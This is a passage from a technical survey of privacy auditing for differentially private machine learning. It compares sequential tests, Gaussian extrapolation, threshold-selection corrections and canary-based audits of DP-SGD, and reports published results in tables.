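*Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Alabi, 2026) studies Rényi differential privacy, a variant that limits an average of the privacy loss and that many accounting programs use internally. It derives how many samples its auditing method needs and proves that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can succeed with fewer. Samples alone give a valid lower bound on the leakage, which can refute a privacy claim. Verifying the claim requires an upper bound, and samples give no useful one without further assumptions, because a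 few outputs that never appeared in the sample could dominate the average.

In *DP-Auditorium*, Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2023) describe an open-source Google library for testing private algorithms. They write that passing one of its tests "is not enough evidence to accept" the privacy claim. They consider it a hard open problem to build testers that could confirm a guarantee for algorithms with very many outputs, or across all datasets.

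### An audit with a million models

One audit has used enough runs to make the ceiling irrelevant. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) trained private image classifiers with as many as 947 million parameters. Auditing models of that size thousands of times was impractical, so they audited their DP-SGD code on LeNet, a small early network for recognising digits, and trained a million copies for each of eight settings.

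The settings combined four proven values of ε (1, 2, 4 and 8) with two training set sizes, all 60,000 MNIST images or only 100. For each setting, Berrada and colleagues first searched for conditions that would make the canary easy to detect. They varied the learning rate, the clipping norm, the number of updates and the canary itself, and trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it for each combination. A blank image was consistently a better canary than random noise or a mislabelled digit. All models started from the same parameters, because random starting points weaken the attack.

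They then trained 500,000 models on each side with the best combination. They used the first 10,000 on each side to choose the threshold and the remaining 980,000 across both sides to compute the bound at 99.9% confidence. Because they chose and tested the threshold on separate models, the bound is valid without any assumption about the shape of the distributions.

The small network and short training kept the amount of computation low. With 100 images, each model needed at most 100 updates on batches of 64, or 6,400 gradient calculations. The audits on 60,000 images took much more computation, with up to 1,000 updates on batches of 4,096.

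| Proven ε | Audited ε, 100 images | Audited ε, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 0.456 |
| 4 | 2.461 | 1.139 |
| 8 | 4.327 | 2.153 |

No setting showed a violation. An audit of this size can report an ε of up to about 11, even at 99.9% confidence, so the number of runs cannot explain why the audited values fall so far below 8. Like other audits that look only at the finished model, this one cannot distinguish a weak attack from low leakage. The much higher values with 100 images suggest that the training setup matters a great deal. But Berrada and colleagues set δ to one over the number of records, which is 0.01 with 100 images and far looser than a developer would normally claim.

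Berrada and colleagues call the test incomplete and say it indicates that their code has no "major issues". They also relied on independent code reviews and on unit tests of the critical parts. Their caution seems right, because if the audit kept recovering only the same share of ε as it did with 60,000 images, it would not detect a fault until the true ε reached about 30.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

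An auditor who doesn't know how large a violation might be could train models one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is convincing. Repeating an ordinary significance test after each model makes false positives more likely. Kutta and colleagues simulated data with no effect and ran a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation. By the 200th observation, the test had wrongly detected an effect in about 24% of the simulations, and with enough observations it would do so in all of them.

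Sequential tests solve this problem by changing the evidence they track. González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, set up the audit as a series of bets against the developer's claim. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. In each round, the program produces one output X with the canary and one output Y without it, and the auditor multiplies the stake by

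1 + λ · (f(X) − f(Y) − τ).

Here f is a scoring function that the method learns from earlier outputs, and λ is the size of the bet. The threshold τ = √2 · (1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)) is the largest average difference in scores that the claimed (ε, δ) allows. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, however the auditor bets, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can check after every round and report a violation as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the average difference exceeds τ, the claim is false and the stake eventually grows exponentially.

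In their experiments, González and colleagues cut the number of samples needed to detect known violations from 50,000 to a few hundred. They also detected faulty DP-SGD in less than one full training run, which is possible only when the auditor can collect observations during training. An auditor who sees only finished models gets one observation per run.

Kutta and colleagues built a sequential test for the whole trade-off curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. They proved that it stops as early as any test could, up to a logarithmic factor. On faulty algorithms with small ε, it needed roughly 10% to 25% of the samples González and colleagues reported. It also kept detecting the faults at larger ε. They warn against using these results to rank the two methods in general, because the methods test different privacy claims and the results depend on how each is set up.

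Sequential tests save the most runs when the violation is large and the claimed ε is small. Refuting a large ε still takes many runs. At a claimed ε of 8, τ in the method of González and colleagues is 1.4133, while f(X) − f(Y) cannot exceed √2, or about 1.4142. Even if every output revealed whether the canary was included, the largest bet their theorem permits would raise the stake by only 0.028% per round. The stake would take about 10,800 rounds to reach 20, nearly as many as the 11,000 runs per side the fixed-size audit needs.

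If the code is correct, the stake will probably never reach 20, which is what would stop the test. González and colleagues' guarantee that the test stops after a finite number of rounds on average applies only when there is a violation that it can detect on the chosen pair of datasets. Otherwise the auditor stops when the money runs out, so what a clean result excludes depends on the budget. The stake grows at a rate at least proportional to the square of the margin by which the difference exceeds τ, so a violation with half the margin can take about four times as many rounds to detect. The test may never detect some violations, because code can break its (ε, δ) claim without pushing the difference above τ.

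An unfinished sequential test can be continued later without breaking its 5% limit on false accusations. If the stake is 6 when the first auditor stops, the next one can start from 6. In contrast, adding runs to a fixed-size audit because its result was inconclusive would break the confidence level it was designed for.

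## Statistical shortcuts and when their lower bounds are valid

Most audits that come close to the proven ε rely on two shortcuts. The auditor assumes the trade-off curve is Gaussian, which makes it possible to report a large ε from a few hundred training runs, and tries many thresholds on the same models and reports the best result. Modi and colleagues treat both as heuristics because either can push the audited ε above the true ε more often than the stated confidence level allows.

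### Reading ε off a Gaussian curve

The direct method calculates ε from the two error rates. Nasr and colleagues proposed calculating μ first. The auditor takes the upper confidence limits for the false-alarm rate, ᾱ, and the miss rate, β̄, and finds the Gaussian curve that passes through that point:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄).

The conversion formula for Gaussian differential privacy then turns μ into an ε at the chosen δ. Modi and colleagues call this GDP extrapolation.

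In the earlier example, the attack detected the canary in 300 of 1,000 models and raised false alarms for 20 of the 1,000 models without it. The confidence limits are ᾱ = 3.07% and β̄ = 72.8%, so μ = 1.87 − 0.61 = 1.26. At δ = 10⁻⁵ this corresponds to an ε of about 5.75, compared with 2.18 from the direct method on the same counts. If the developer claimed ε = 4, the direct audit would find no violation, but the extrapolated one would.

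The two numbers differ so much because ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ depends on very rare outcomes. If the curve is Gaussian with μ = 1.26, an attack can reveal the full 5.75 only with a threshold so strict that it would detect the canary about once in 23,000 runs and raise a false alarm about once in 9 million. An audit with 1,000 runs per side will almost never produce such outcomes, but it can estimate μ from common ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this to estimating the mean and variance of Gaussian data from a few samples and then inferring the tails. In one of their audits, the direct method needed 100 million observations to reach the proven ε, while extrapolation needed 1,000.

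Extrapolation also raises the largest lower bound on ε that an audit can report. With 1,000 runs per side and an attack that makes no errors, the direct bound cannot exceed 5.6, but the extrapolated bound can reach about 36.

The direct method can mislead too. Nasr and colleagues describe a Gaussian algorithm with ε = 1 and an attack that is optimal at a false-alarm rate of 23%. Even with infinitely many runs, the direct method gives a lower bound of only 0.3 at that threshold, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the proof is loose.

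Trade-off curves are convex, so an auditor who has tested two thresholds can draw a straight line between the two points and calculate ε from the line without assuming a Gaussian curve. Modi and colleagues proved that this never gives a higher ε than the better of the two points, so all of the gain from extrapolation comes from the Gaussian assumption.

### When the curve is not Gaussian

The first half of the calculation is valid for any algorithm. An algorithm satisfies μ-GDP only if its whole trade-off curve lies on or above the Gaussian one, so a single point below the Gaussian curve shows that the algorithm is not μ-GDP. The step from μ to ε is not valid for every algorithm, because an algorithm can fail μ-GDP and still satisfy the (ε, δ) guarantee that μ-GDP implies.

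A program that reports whether the canary was in the data, but lies 27% of the time, has an ε of almost exactly 1 with δ = 0. An auditor with plenty of runs would measure both error rates at 27%, fit μ ≈ 1.23 and report an ε of about 5.6. DP-SGD does not work like this program, but faulty code can have a trade-off curve of any shape. If the developer claims the entire curve that the accountant computes, a point below that curve proves a fault, but it does not prove that the (ε, δ) claim is false. This is one reason Annamalai and colleagues want auditors to state exactly which guarantee they are auditing.

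Modi and colleagues proved that the Gaussian assumption can fail for the building blocks of DP-SGD itself. Their first counterexample is a single subsampled step. The dataset contains one number, either 0 or 1. The program includes it with probability ½ and adds noise from N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the number is 0, the output follows N(0,1). If it is 1, the output comes from N(0,1) half the time and from N(1,1) the other half. The best attack guesses "1" when the output exceeds a threshold t, which gives the error rates

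α = 1 − Φ(t) and β = ½Φ(t) + ½Φ(t − 1).

If this curve were Gaussian, some fixed μ would make β equal to Φ(t − μ) at every t. Differentiating both expressions and dividing by the density of N(0,1) at t gives

½ + ½e^(t − ½) = e^(μt − μ²/2).

As t goes to minus infinity, the left side approaches ½ and the right side approaches 0, so no μ works.

The proof does not show how large the error in the extrapolated ε would be, but that error is easy to calculate. The next table assumes unlimited runs, so its values contain no sampling error.

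| Threshold t | False-alarm rate | Fitted μ | Extrapolated ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.74 | 3.1 |

The true ε is about 3.5. The estimate depends on the threshold, which would not happen with a Gaussian curve, but in this example it is too low unless the false-alarm rate is below about one in a million. Nasr and colleagues report that the Gaussian approximation gives conservative estimates for subsampled steps in practice, and this calculation agrees with their finding. The lying program shows that the approximation can also overestimate ε.

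In the second counterexample, the attacker sees only the last output of a chain of steps. The first step draws a number X from N(0,1), independently of the data. The second step outputs the data value plus N(0,1) noise if X is positive, and only noise otherwise. If the attacker could see X, they would know whether the data had any effect, and would face a Gaussian problem when it did. Without X, they face the same half-and-half mixture as before.

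### The argument from many steps

The usual defense of extrapolation is a central limit theorem that Dong and colleagues proved for trade-off curves. When an algorithm combines many steps that each leak a little, the combined curve approaches a Gaussian one. DP-SGD takes thousands of steps, so its curve should be nearly Gaussian even though one subsampled step is not.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, measured how closely a Gaussian curve fits DP-SGD's trade-off curve. They used a numerical accountant to compute the exact curve for a published image-classification configuration with 2,000 steps, a sampling rate of 0.33 and a noise multiplier of 9.4. They measured misfit as how far one curve has to shift along both error rates to cover the other. The misfit was 0.1 percentage points for the best Gaussian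 curve and 21.7 for a single (ε, δ) pair. This is good evidence that the Gaussian parameter μ describes such a run well. They recommend checking the fit for each algorithm, because it is not always this good, and they warn that the standard formula for μ from the central limit theorem understates the leakage.

The defense has gaps when applied to audits. A misfit of 0.1 percentage points is small relative to the whole curve but a hundred times larger than δ = 10⁻⁵, so it does not by itself show that the two curves agree on ε at that δ. Gomez and colleagues also fit the Gaussian curve so that it slightly overstates the leakage, which is safe for a guarantee but not for a lower bound. The theorem also applies to an attacker who sees the output of every step. Modi and colleagues point out that its proof does not carry over to attackers who see only the final model, a setting where several auditors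 have used extrapolation to report nearly tight results.

The assumption is safest when the auditor sees every step and puts a gradient canary in every batch. Correct code then adds Gaussian noise to a fixed shift, so the curve is exactly Gaussian after any number of steps.

Auditors can also replace the Gaussian curve with a more suitable one. Nasr and colleagues approximate the curve of subsampled DP-SGD from the accountant's ε values at several values of δ, which loosens the bound by an amount on the order of 0.1. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) uses the subsampled Gaussian's own curve. Annamalai and colleagues found few tight audits that include subsampling, and still regard tight guarantees for specific algorithms as an open challenge.

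Kim and colleagues estimate the Rényi divergence between the two output distributions, which avoids choosing a curve. Their simplest lower bound is the estimate minus ln(1/β)/(α − 1), where α is the order of the divergence and β is now the allowed chance of error. At 95% confidence and α = 2, the highest order in their experiments, the subtracted term is 3.0.

### Choosing the best of many thresholds

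The second shortcut is choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. An auditor with 1,000 models on each side has up to 2,000 scores and can place a threshold between any two of them. The Clopper-Pearson interval holds for a threshold fixed before looking at the scores. An auditor who tries every threshold and keeps the highest ε will tend to pick one where chance favoured the attack, which Modi and colleagues call false discovery. The same thing happens when an auditor tries several canaries or learning rates and reports the best result, so Modi and colleagues tuned those settings on models they then discarded.

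Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that bounds obtained this way are technically invalid, but explained that the practice "has become common". They also thought it harmless for their method because an exactly Gaussian curve gives the same μ at every threshold. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) respond in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that this is true only of the underlying distributions. The counts in any actual audit contain noise, and taking the maximum favors thresholds where that noise raises the estimate.

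One test used 10,000 simulated audits for each combination of μ and number of runs. Scores were drawn from N(0,1) and N(μ,1), so the true μ was known and the attack was the best possible. A 95% bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. With the threshold fixed in advance, the bound exceeded it in at most 0.3%. With the best threshold chosen afterward, it did so in up to 3.3% of audits with 100 runs per side, 9.0% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. More runs made the problem worse, presumably because they offer more thresholds to choose from. Small audits stayed within the 5% limit only because the Clopper-Pearson method is conservative.

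Modi and colleagues describe two remedies. The auditor can choose the threshold on one set of models and calculate the bound on fresh ones, or use all the models for both steps and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed chance of error by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each confidence limit may fail only 0.025% of the time instead of 2.5%. In the example with 300 detections and 20 false alarms, this lowers the direct bound from 2.18 to about 1.8.

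Dorseuil and colleagues suggest two other methods. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives limits that hold at every threshold at once, so the auditor can try any number of thresholds. Its margin of error is the same for every error rate, 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 runs per side at 95% confidence. That hardly matters for a false-alarm rate of 30%, but it matters a lot at 2%, and the direct bound in the example would drop to 1.4. The other method, K-fold selection, which they recommend as a default, splits the models into five groups, chooses a threshold on each group in turn, tests it on the remaining four at a stricter confidence level, and reports the highest result.

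### What the corrections cost

Modi and colleagues calculated the audited ε with and without each shortcut. For ordinary DP-SGD on MNIST, with a proven ε of 10, a blank image as the canary and 200 models on each side, they obtained:

| Models used only to choose the threshold | Direct bound | Gaussian extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.71 |
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 1.58 |
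| 75% | 0.67 | 2.71 |

The audit recovers more than a third of the proven ε with both shortcuts and less than 7% with neither. The bounds are highest when the fewest fresh models remain for testing, so much of the variation between the rows is probably chance. An auditor who picked the best row would repeat the same error.

In their DP-SGD experiments, Modi and colleagues found that using fresh models often reduces the audited ε by a factor of 3 to 10, and that the Bonferroni correction often reduces it to almost zero. They advise against taking reported values at face value unless the auditor has accounted for the selection.

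Dorseuil and colleagues reran published audits, changing only how they chose the threshold. Two of the researchers, Annamalai and Papernot, had co-written audits on the list. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions.

| Audit | Proven ε | Best threshold, uncorrected | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (every-step access) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |
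| Annamalai and De Cristofaro (final model) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (final model) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The relative loss is largest at small ε and also depends on the number of runs. The audit by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot lost the least and used 5,000 runs. These losses are much smaller than those Modi and colleagues report, partly because all the audits in this table still convert μ to ε through a Gaussian curve. Dorseuil and colleagues kept that shortcut when they corrected the other one.

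Only part of the reduction comes from removing bias. The valid methods are also conservative. Their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of the simulated audits, although 5% was allowed, so they understate the leakage that the audit found. Better statistics can also help an auditor who takes no invalid shortcuts. Jagielski and colleagues had used fresh models from the start, and K-fold selection raised their bounds by up to 40%.

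### Bayesian intervals for ε

Some of this caution comes from treating the two error rates separately. The usual method takes the unfavourable end of the interval for each rate, but both rates are unlikely to be at their unfavourable ends at once. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) treats the rates jointly. Its method starts from a prior distribution for each rate that does not strongly favour any value, updates it with the observed counts, and uses the result to calculate how probable each value of ε is. The interval for ε comes directly from that distribution.

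In their example, an attack on 200 models detects the canary in 65 of the 100 models trained with one and raises false alarms on 25 of the 100 trained without one. Combining separate 90% intervals for the two rates puts ε between 0.295 and 1.489, while calculating from both rates jointly narrows this to between 0.522 and 1.268. For an attack that is right 60% of the time, the joint calculation needed just over 500 samples to estimate ε within 0.15, compared with about 1,500 for Clopper-Pearson. *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) continues this work, and its estimates also depend heavily on attack strength.

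The upper end of such an interval, 1.268 in the example, limits only what this attack achieves, and a better attack could reveal more. The probability attached to the lower end depends on the prior, whereas a 95% Clopper-Pearson bound comes from a procedure that fails in at most 5% of repeated audits, whatever the true error rates are. Nasr and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that the Bayesian calculation requires a numerical approximation whose effect on the bound's validity is unclear. They still report Bayesian results, which are their tightest. For the CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 8, the algorithm's own trade-off curve gave lower bounds of 5.80 with Clopper-Pearson and 7.09 with the Bayesian interval, while the direct method gives only 3.63 and 5.07, respectively.

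Dorseuil and colleagues left Bayesian intervals for future work, so it is not known how often a Bayesian bound exceeds the true value when the auditor also picks the best threshold.

### False tightness and false violations

An inflated lower bound makes a clean audit look more sensitive to faulty code than it was. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the every-step audit at a proven ε of 8, the uncorrected bound averaged 6.83 and the best valid bound 5.38. If each bound stayed the same fraction of the true ε for faulty code, the uncorrected audit would appear to detect a violation once the true ε reached about 9.4, while a valid audit would not detect one until about 12.

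Inflation can also make an audit report a violation when the code is correct. Dorseuil and colleagues estimate that a correct implementation could fail up to one audit in five, instead of the one in twenty expected at a 95% confidence level. This requires a very strong attack, because a bound at a fifth of the proven ε would have to increase more than fivefold to exceed it. They think this is why the bias went unnoticed for so long.

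Uncorrected bounds are most likely to show a false violation in the tightest audits. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the every-step audit at a proven ε of 16, the uncorrected bound averaged 14.08, with a standard deviation of 1.75 across repetitions. A result little more than one standard deviation above the average would exceed 16 and falsely suggest a violation. The best valid bound averaged 11.95 with a standard deviation of 1.18, so a result would have to be more than three standard deviations above the average to exceed 16. An auditor who finds a violation after trying many thresholds can check it by training new models and testing them at the threshold already chosen.

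## Audits in which the auditor sees every training step

In the audits that come closest to the proven ε, the auditor sees the noisy update at every step and inserts a gradient canary. The privacy proof assumes almost exactly this attacker. If the program is correct and the audited ε is still below the proven ε, the usual cause is too little data or a poor choice of attack.

### The attack

The auditor uses a gradient canary that equals C at one of the network's parameters and zero everywhere else. After each step, the auditor reads off the value of the noisy sum at that parameter, which gives one score, X_t. In the model that *Let's Ask Gauss* uses, the score is

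without the canary: X_t = Z_t

with the canary: X_t = B_t · C + Z_t

where Z_t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and B_t is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

The canary is missing from most steps, so the auditor can learn almost nothing from a single score but much more from the total over all T steps. The total has a mean of 0 without the canary and qTC with it. Its standard deviation is about σC√T either way, so the two means are about q√T/σ standard deviations apart. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, the CIFAR-10 models with a proven ε of 8 had q = 0.082, T = 2,500 and σ = 2.62. The canary took part in about 205 steps, which raised the total by 205C. The noise in the total had a standard deviation of 131C, so the means were 1.56 standard deviations apart. If both totals are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, this separation corresponds to an ε of about 7.4 at δ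 = 10⁻⁵.

### Why a stronger attack would gain little

An attacker who already knows the other examples' gradients loses nothing by reading only the one parameter that the canary changes. The program adds independent noise to each parameter, so the millions of others are distributed the same way with or without the canary.

A gradient canary also produces the worst case that the accountant calculates. The proof allows one record to shift the gradient sum by at most C, in any direction, and bounds how well an attacker could distinguish pure noise from noise that includes this shift with probability q. The canary has length C at every step, so the auditor must distinguish the same two cases.

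Adding up the scores is slightly worse than the best possible test, which would multiply the likelihood ratios of the steps. With C = 1, the ratio for one step is

1 − q + q · exp((X_t − ½)/σ²).

At σ = 2.62 the logarithm of this ratio is nearly linear in X_t, so the sum does almost as well. With much less noise the logarithm curves, and a good test would give the rare large scores extra weight. Using the sum loses a little at σ = 2.62, and the totals are slightly more spread out when the canary is present. Together these effects explain some of the difference between 7.4 and 8.

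In real training, the model at each step depends on the noise of earlier steps, which could complicate the analysis. *Let's Ask Gauss* proves that the simple statistical model still holds exactly if the canary's clipped gradient has length C at every step and the other examples' gradients have no component in the canary's direction. The auditor guarantees the first condition by building the canary. To check the second, which holds only approximately, the paper compared real scores with 500 simulations that left out the other examples. The real and simulated scores matched except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores.

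In a network with a million parameters, a gradient of length C typically has a value of about C/1,000 at any one parameter. If the signs are random, 4,096 such gradients add up to roughly 0.06C at the canary's parameter, far less than the noise of 2.62C.

### The first tight audit, in 2021

Nasr and colleagues reached the proven ε in 2021 by giving the attacker more and more power. They tested six attackers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records.

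The weakest attacker queried the finished model about an ordinary record. The second inserted a malicious example, optimised against models trained on similar data, and extracted more information. The third also saw every intermediate model, which helped surprisingly little. The fourth inserted a new malicious example at each step, which raised the audited ε from 0.25 to 0.37 on the Purchase dataset, where the proven ε was 2.

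The fifth attacker inserted gradients. It found the parameters that had changed least early in training, pushed half up and half down, and later looked for that pattern in the model's weights. At a proven ε of 1, the audited ε was 0.3, which Nasr and colleagues call almost tight. The gap grew at larger ε.

Only the sixth attacker came close to the proven value, with an audited ε of 3.6 when the proven ε was 4. It also chose the dataset, labelling random inputs with the untrained network's predictions so that the ordinary examples had almost no gradient. Noise would soon have moved the network away from that state, so the attacker kept the network fixed by setting the learning rate to zero. Nobody would train a model this way, but the guarantee covers any dataset and any learning rate.

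Nasr and colleagues attributed the large gap on ordinary data to the gradients of the other examples, which act as extra noise that isn't counted in the proof. The number of trials probably mattered too. They ran the sixth attack a million times but the others only 1,000 times, and calculated ε by the direct method. For a Gaussian trade-off curve with an ε of 4, even a perfect attack would typically give a direct bound of only about 1.3 from 1,000 runs on each side. This figure is only a guide because their training was not exactly Gaussian, but an audited ε well below 4 was likely however much the models leaked.

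### Tight audits on ordinary data, in 2023

Two years later, Nasr and colleagues closed most of the gap without choosing the dataset. Their main change was to treat every training step as a separate experiment. They trained one model with the canary in every batch and another without it, and recorded one score per step for each model. Two runs of 2,500 steps therefore give 2,500 scores with the canary and 2,500 without it.

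The two sets of scores give a lower bound on the leakage of a single step. Because the canary is in every batch, this bound is effectively an estimate of how much noise the program adds. The auditors then use the accountant to compute the ε that this much noise would give over the whole run at training's normal sampling rate.

The audited model was a Wide ResNet, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10. It reached 79% test accuracy with a proven ε of 8, so it was accurate enough to be useful. The table compares ways of calculating the bound from the same kind of attack. All the bounds are at 95% confidence, and all are somewhat inflated because the threshold was chosen on the same scores used to calculate them.

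| Method | Proven ε = 1 | Proven ε = 4 | Proven ε = 8 | Proven ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, Clopper-Pearson | 0.41 | 1.37 | 3.63 | 5.25 |
| Direct, Katz | 0.49 | 1.65 | 4.17 | 7.52 |
| Direct, Bayesian | 0.62 | 2.65 | 5.07 | 5.25 |
| Trade-off curve, Clopper-Pearson | 0.75 | 3.40 | 5.80 | 11.14 |
| Trade-off curve, Bayesian | 0.95 | 3.73 | 7.09 | 13.95 |

(The Katz interval bounds the ratio of the two error rates and ignores δ. The two entries of 5.25 are probably a copying error, since the published rows agree at ε = 16 for every dataset.)

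When the proven ε is 1, an auditor could report 0.41 or 0.95 depending only on the statistical method. Nasr and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the trade-off curve, whichever confidence interval they use.

The dataset made little difference. At a proven ε of 8, the Bayesian bound was 7.12 for a smaller convolutional network, 6.94 on Purchase, and 7.12 for the Wide ResNet on images with random pixels and labels. This contradicts an earlier suggestion that leakage depends strongly on the data even when the attacker sees every step. The shape of the canary also mattered little, though a gradient concentrated on one parameter did slightly better than one spread evenly or at random over all parameters.

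Sampling error can explain most of the remaining gap. With σ = 2.62 and the canary in every batch, the scores with and without it are 0.38 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them gives error rates of 42.4%. With 2,500 scores on each side, the upper confidence limits are 44.4%, which reduces the estimated separation to 0.28. Over the whole run, that gives an ε of about 5.2, compared with 7.4 for the true separation. Nasr and colleagues reported 5.80 with Clopper-Pearson, after picking the best threshold. So even a nearly perfect attack should give a bound well below 8 with this much data, and more scores would bring it closer.

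### Ordinary examples as canaries

An auditor who sees every step may still have to use a real training example. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues optimised images so that their gradients pointed away from those of typical data. Their audit was nearly tight for a Wide ResNet up to a proven ε of about 10, but for a smaller network its lower bound on ε fell well below the proven value.

On CIFAR-10, the first 250 steps gave a higher bound than all 2,500. One possible reason is that the canary's gradient shrinks as the model learns it, so the later scores mostly add noise to the estimate. The same decline did not appear on random images, and the paper leaves the cause open.

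Bernau, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Identifiability to Choose and Audit ε in Differentially Private Deep Learning*, studied an attacker who knows both candidate datasets and sees every noisy gradient. Real records in one dataset tend to resemble each other and change the gradient by less than the clipping norm C, so the attacker learns less than the proven ε allows. When they scaled the noise to the actual difference between the two datasets' gradients, their bounds became tight on three datasets. Scaling the noise this way is useful for testing an attack, but it does not protect other records, which could change the gradient by more than the noise was meant to hide.

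### Why subsampling makes tightness harder

The 2023 audits avoided subsampling by putting the canary in every batch. If the auditor instead lets the program include it at the usual rate of q = 8.2%, the average score rises by only 0.03 standard deviations. The confidence limits from 2,500 scores allow for an error of about 0.10, so the audited ε would usually be zero. To recover the same share of the leakage as before, the auditor would need about 1/q², or 150, times as many scores, which is roughly 370,000 on each side.

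Summing the scores over a whole run recovers the signal, as in the first calculation, but each canary then gives only one observation per run. Auditors can get more observations by planting thousands of canaries in a single run, but *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* found that these audits also get harder as the sampling rate falls.

Subsampling also changes the shape of the trade-off curve, so the threshold matters more. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested a subsampled step with q = ¼, a noise variance of 0.3 and 10,000 scores. The attack's error rates were worse than both the accountant's curve and an equivalent Gaussian curve predicted, particularly at high false-alarm rates. Nasr and colleagues suggest that a tight audit would need a carefully chosen threshold and a precise false-alarm rate.

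Annamalai and colleagues found few tight audits with subsampling, and these usually cover one step at a time or use simple models. They consider the theory the main obstacle, because an audit can match the proven ε only if the proof is exact. Exact guarantees exist for Gaussian noise with Poisson subsampling under all three common definitions of neighbouring datasets, but not for shuffled batches. An auditor who finds a gap with shuffled batches therefore cannot tell whether the attack or the proof is loose.

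### What a near-match establishes

If the audited ε nearly equals the proven one, a better proof could lower ε only slightly for an attacker with the same powers. Nasr and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2021 and argued that further progress would require a different algorithm or new restrictions on the attacker. Modi and colleagues add that the current bounds may overestimate the leakage when no outsider can insert gradients.

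The 2021 and 2023 audits support this conclusion in different ways. In the 2021 audit, the program included the malicious gradient with probability q and the attacker combined evidence from all steps. This measured subsampling and the accumulation of leakage directly, but on a network that never learned. The networks in the 2023 audit did learn, but the audit measured only the noise in each step and relied on the accountant for subsampling and accumulation. It could therefore give a nearly tight result even if the accountant's formula for subsampling were wrong.

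A near-match shows that the code adds about the right amount of noise relative to C, at least at the parameters the canary used. It is weaker evidence about clipping, because a canary of length C passes unchanged through correct clipping and would also pass through a program that clipped at 2C. In the description of the 2023 audit, the program clips the gradients in the sum after the canary joins the batch, but the pseudocode adds the canary after the noise, where no clipping takes place. To test clipping, an auditor should insert a gradient much longer than C before the clipping step.

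The result also covers only the code that ran. A different network, or a training job spread over several machines, may run code that the audit did not test. Even in the code that did run, the audit can miss a bug. Suppose a bug leaves 1% of the parameters without noise, and the canary moves to a random parameter at each step. It would land on an unprotected parameter about 25 times in 2,500 steps. The attack would always be right at those steps, but its overall error rate would fall only from 42.4% to 42.0%, which is well within sampling error. The audited ε would barely change, though someone looking through the individual scores might notice the 25 exact values.

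Small noise shortfalls are also hard to detect. In the example with a claimed ε of 8 and 2,500 scores on each side, the noise would have to be about a fifth too weak, giving a true ε between 10 and 11, for the audit to report a violation half the time. Kutta and colleagues show that the number of samples an audit needs grows with the inverse square of the distance between the attack's error rates and the claimed trade-off curve. If the noise were only 5% too weak, the auditor would need about 60,000 scores on each side, or roughly 25 times as much training.

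## Audits in which the auditor sees only the final model

Outsiders usually see only the final model, and audits with that access have mostly reported an ε far below the proven one. On CIFAR-10 at a proven ε of 8, Nasr and colleagues obtained 7.09 with access to every training step but only about 1.6 from the final model. Hiding the intermediate models may protect the training data, in which case the true ε for an attacker who sees only the final model is lower than the proven one. Or the attack may be too weak to detect leakage that exists, or both may be true.

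Attacks are harder to design when the auditor sees only the final model. Cebere and colleagues, who audited this setting in 2024, give two reasons. An ordinary canary's gradient often falls short of the clipping norm C, by an amount that depends on the network, so the canary changes the model less than the proof allows. The attacker also doesn't know which gradients the canary produced during training, and so can't look for them in the final model. Most auditors instead use the model's error on the canary, which is only an indirect sign that training used it.

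### The gap in early audits

In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), Jayaraman and Evans reported that their attacks on models trained with DP-SGD revealed much less than the theoretical bounds permitted. A year later, Jagielski and colleagues strengthened the attack by poisoning the training data. They placed their ClipBKD canary along the direction in which the training data vary least, where ordinary examples have little effect. They audited logistic regression and small fully connected networks, and started every model from the same random parameters to remove one source of variation. Their bounds were higher than those of earlier attacks, but Annamalai and De Cristofaro describe them as far from the theoretical values.

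The choice of canary alone can make a large difference to the audited ε, so a gap between it and the proven ε is not necessarily slack in the proof. Modi and colleagues audited one CIFAR-10 network at a proven ε of 10 with several canaries. The audited ε was 0.46 with a blank image, 0.47 with a mislabelled one, 1.14 with an image altered to fool the model, and 2.93 with ClipBKD. An auditor who used only the mislabelled image would have reported about a sixth of the leakage found with ClipBKD.

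### Worst-case starting parameters

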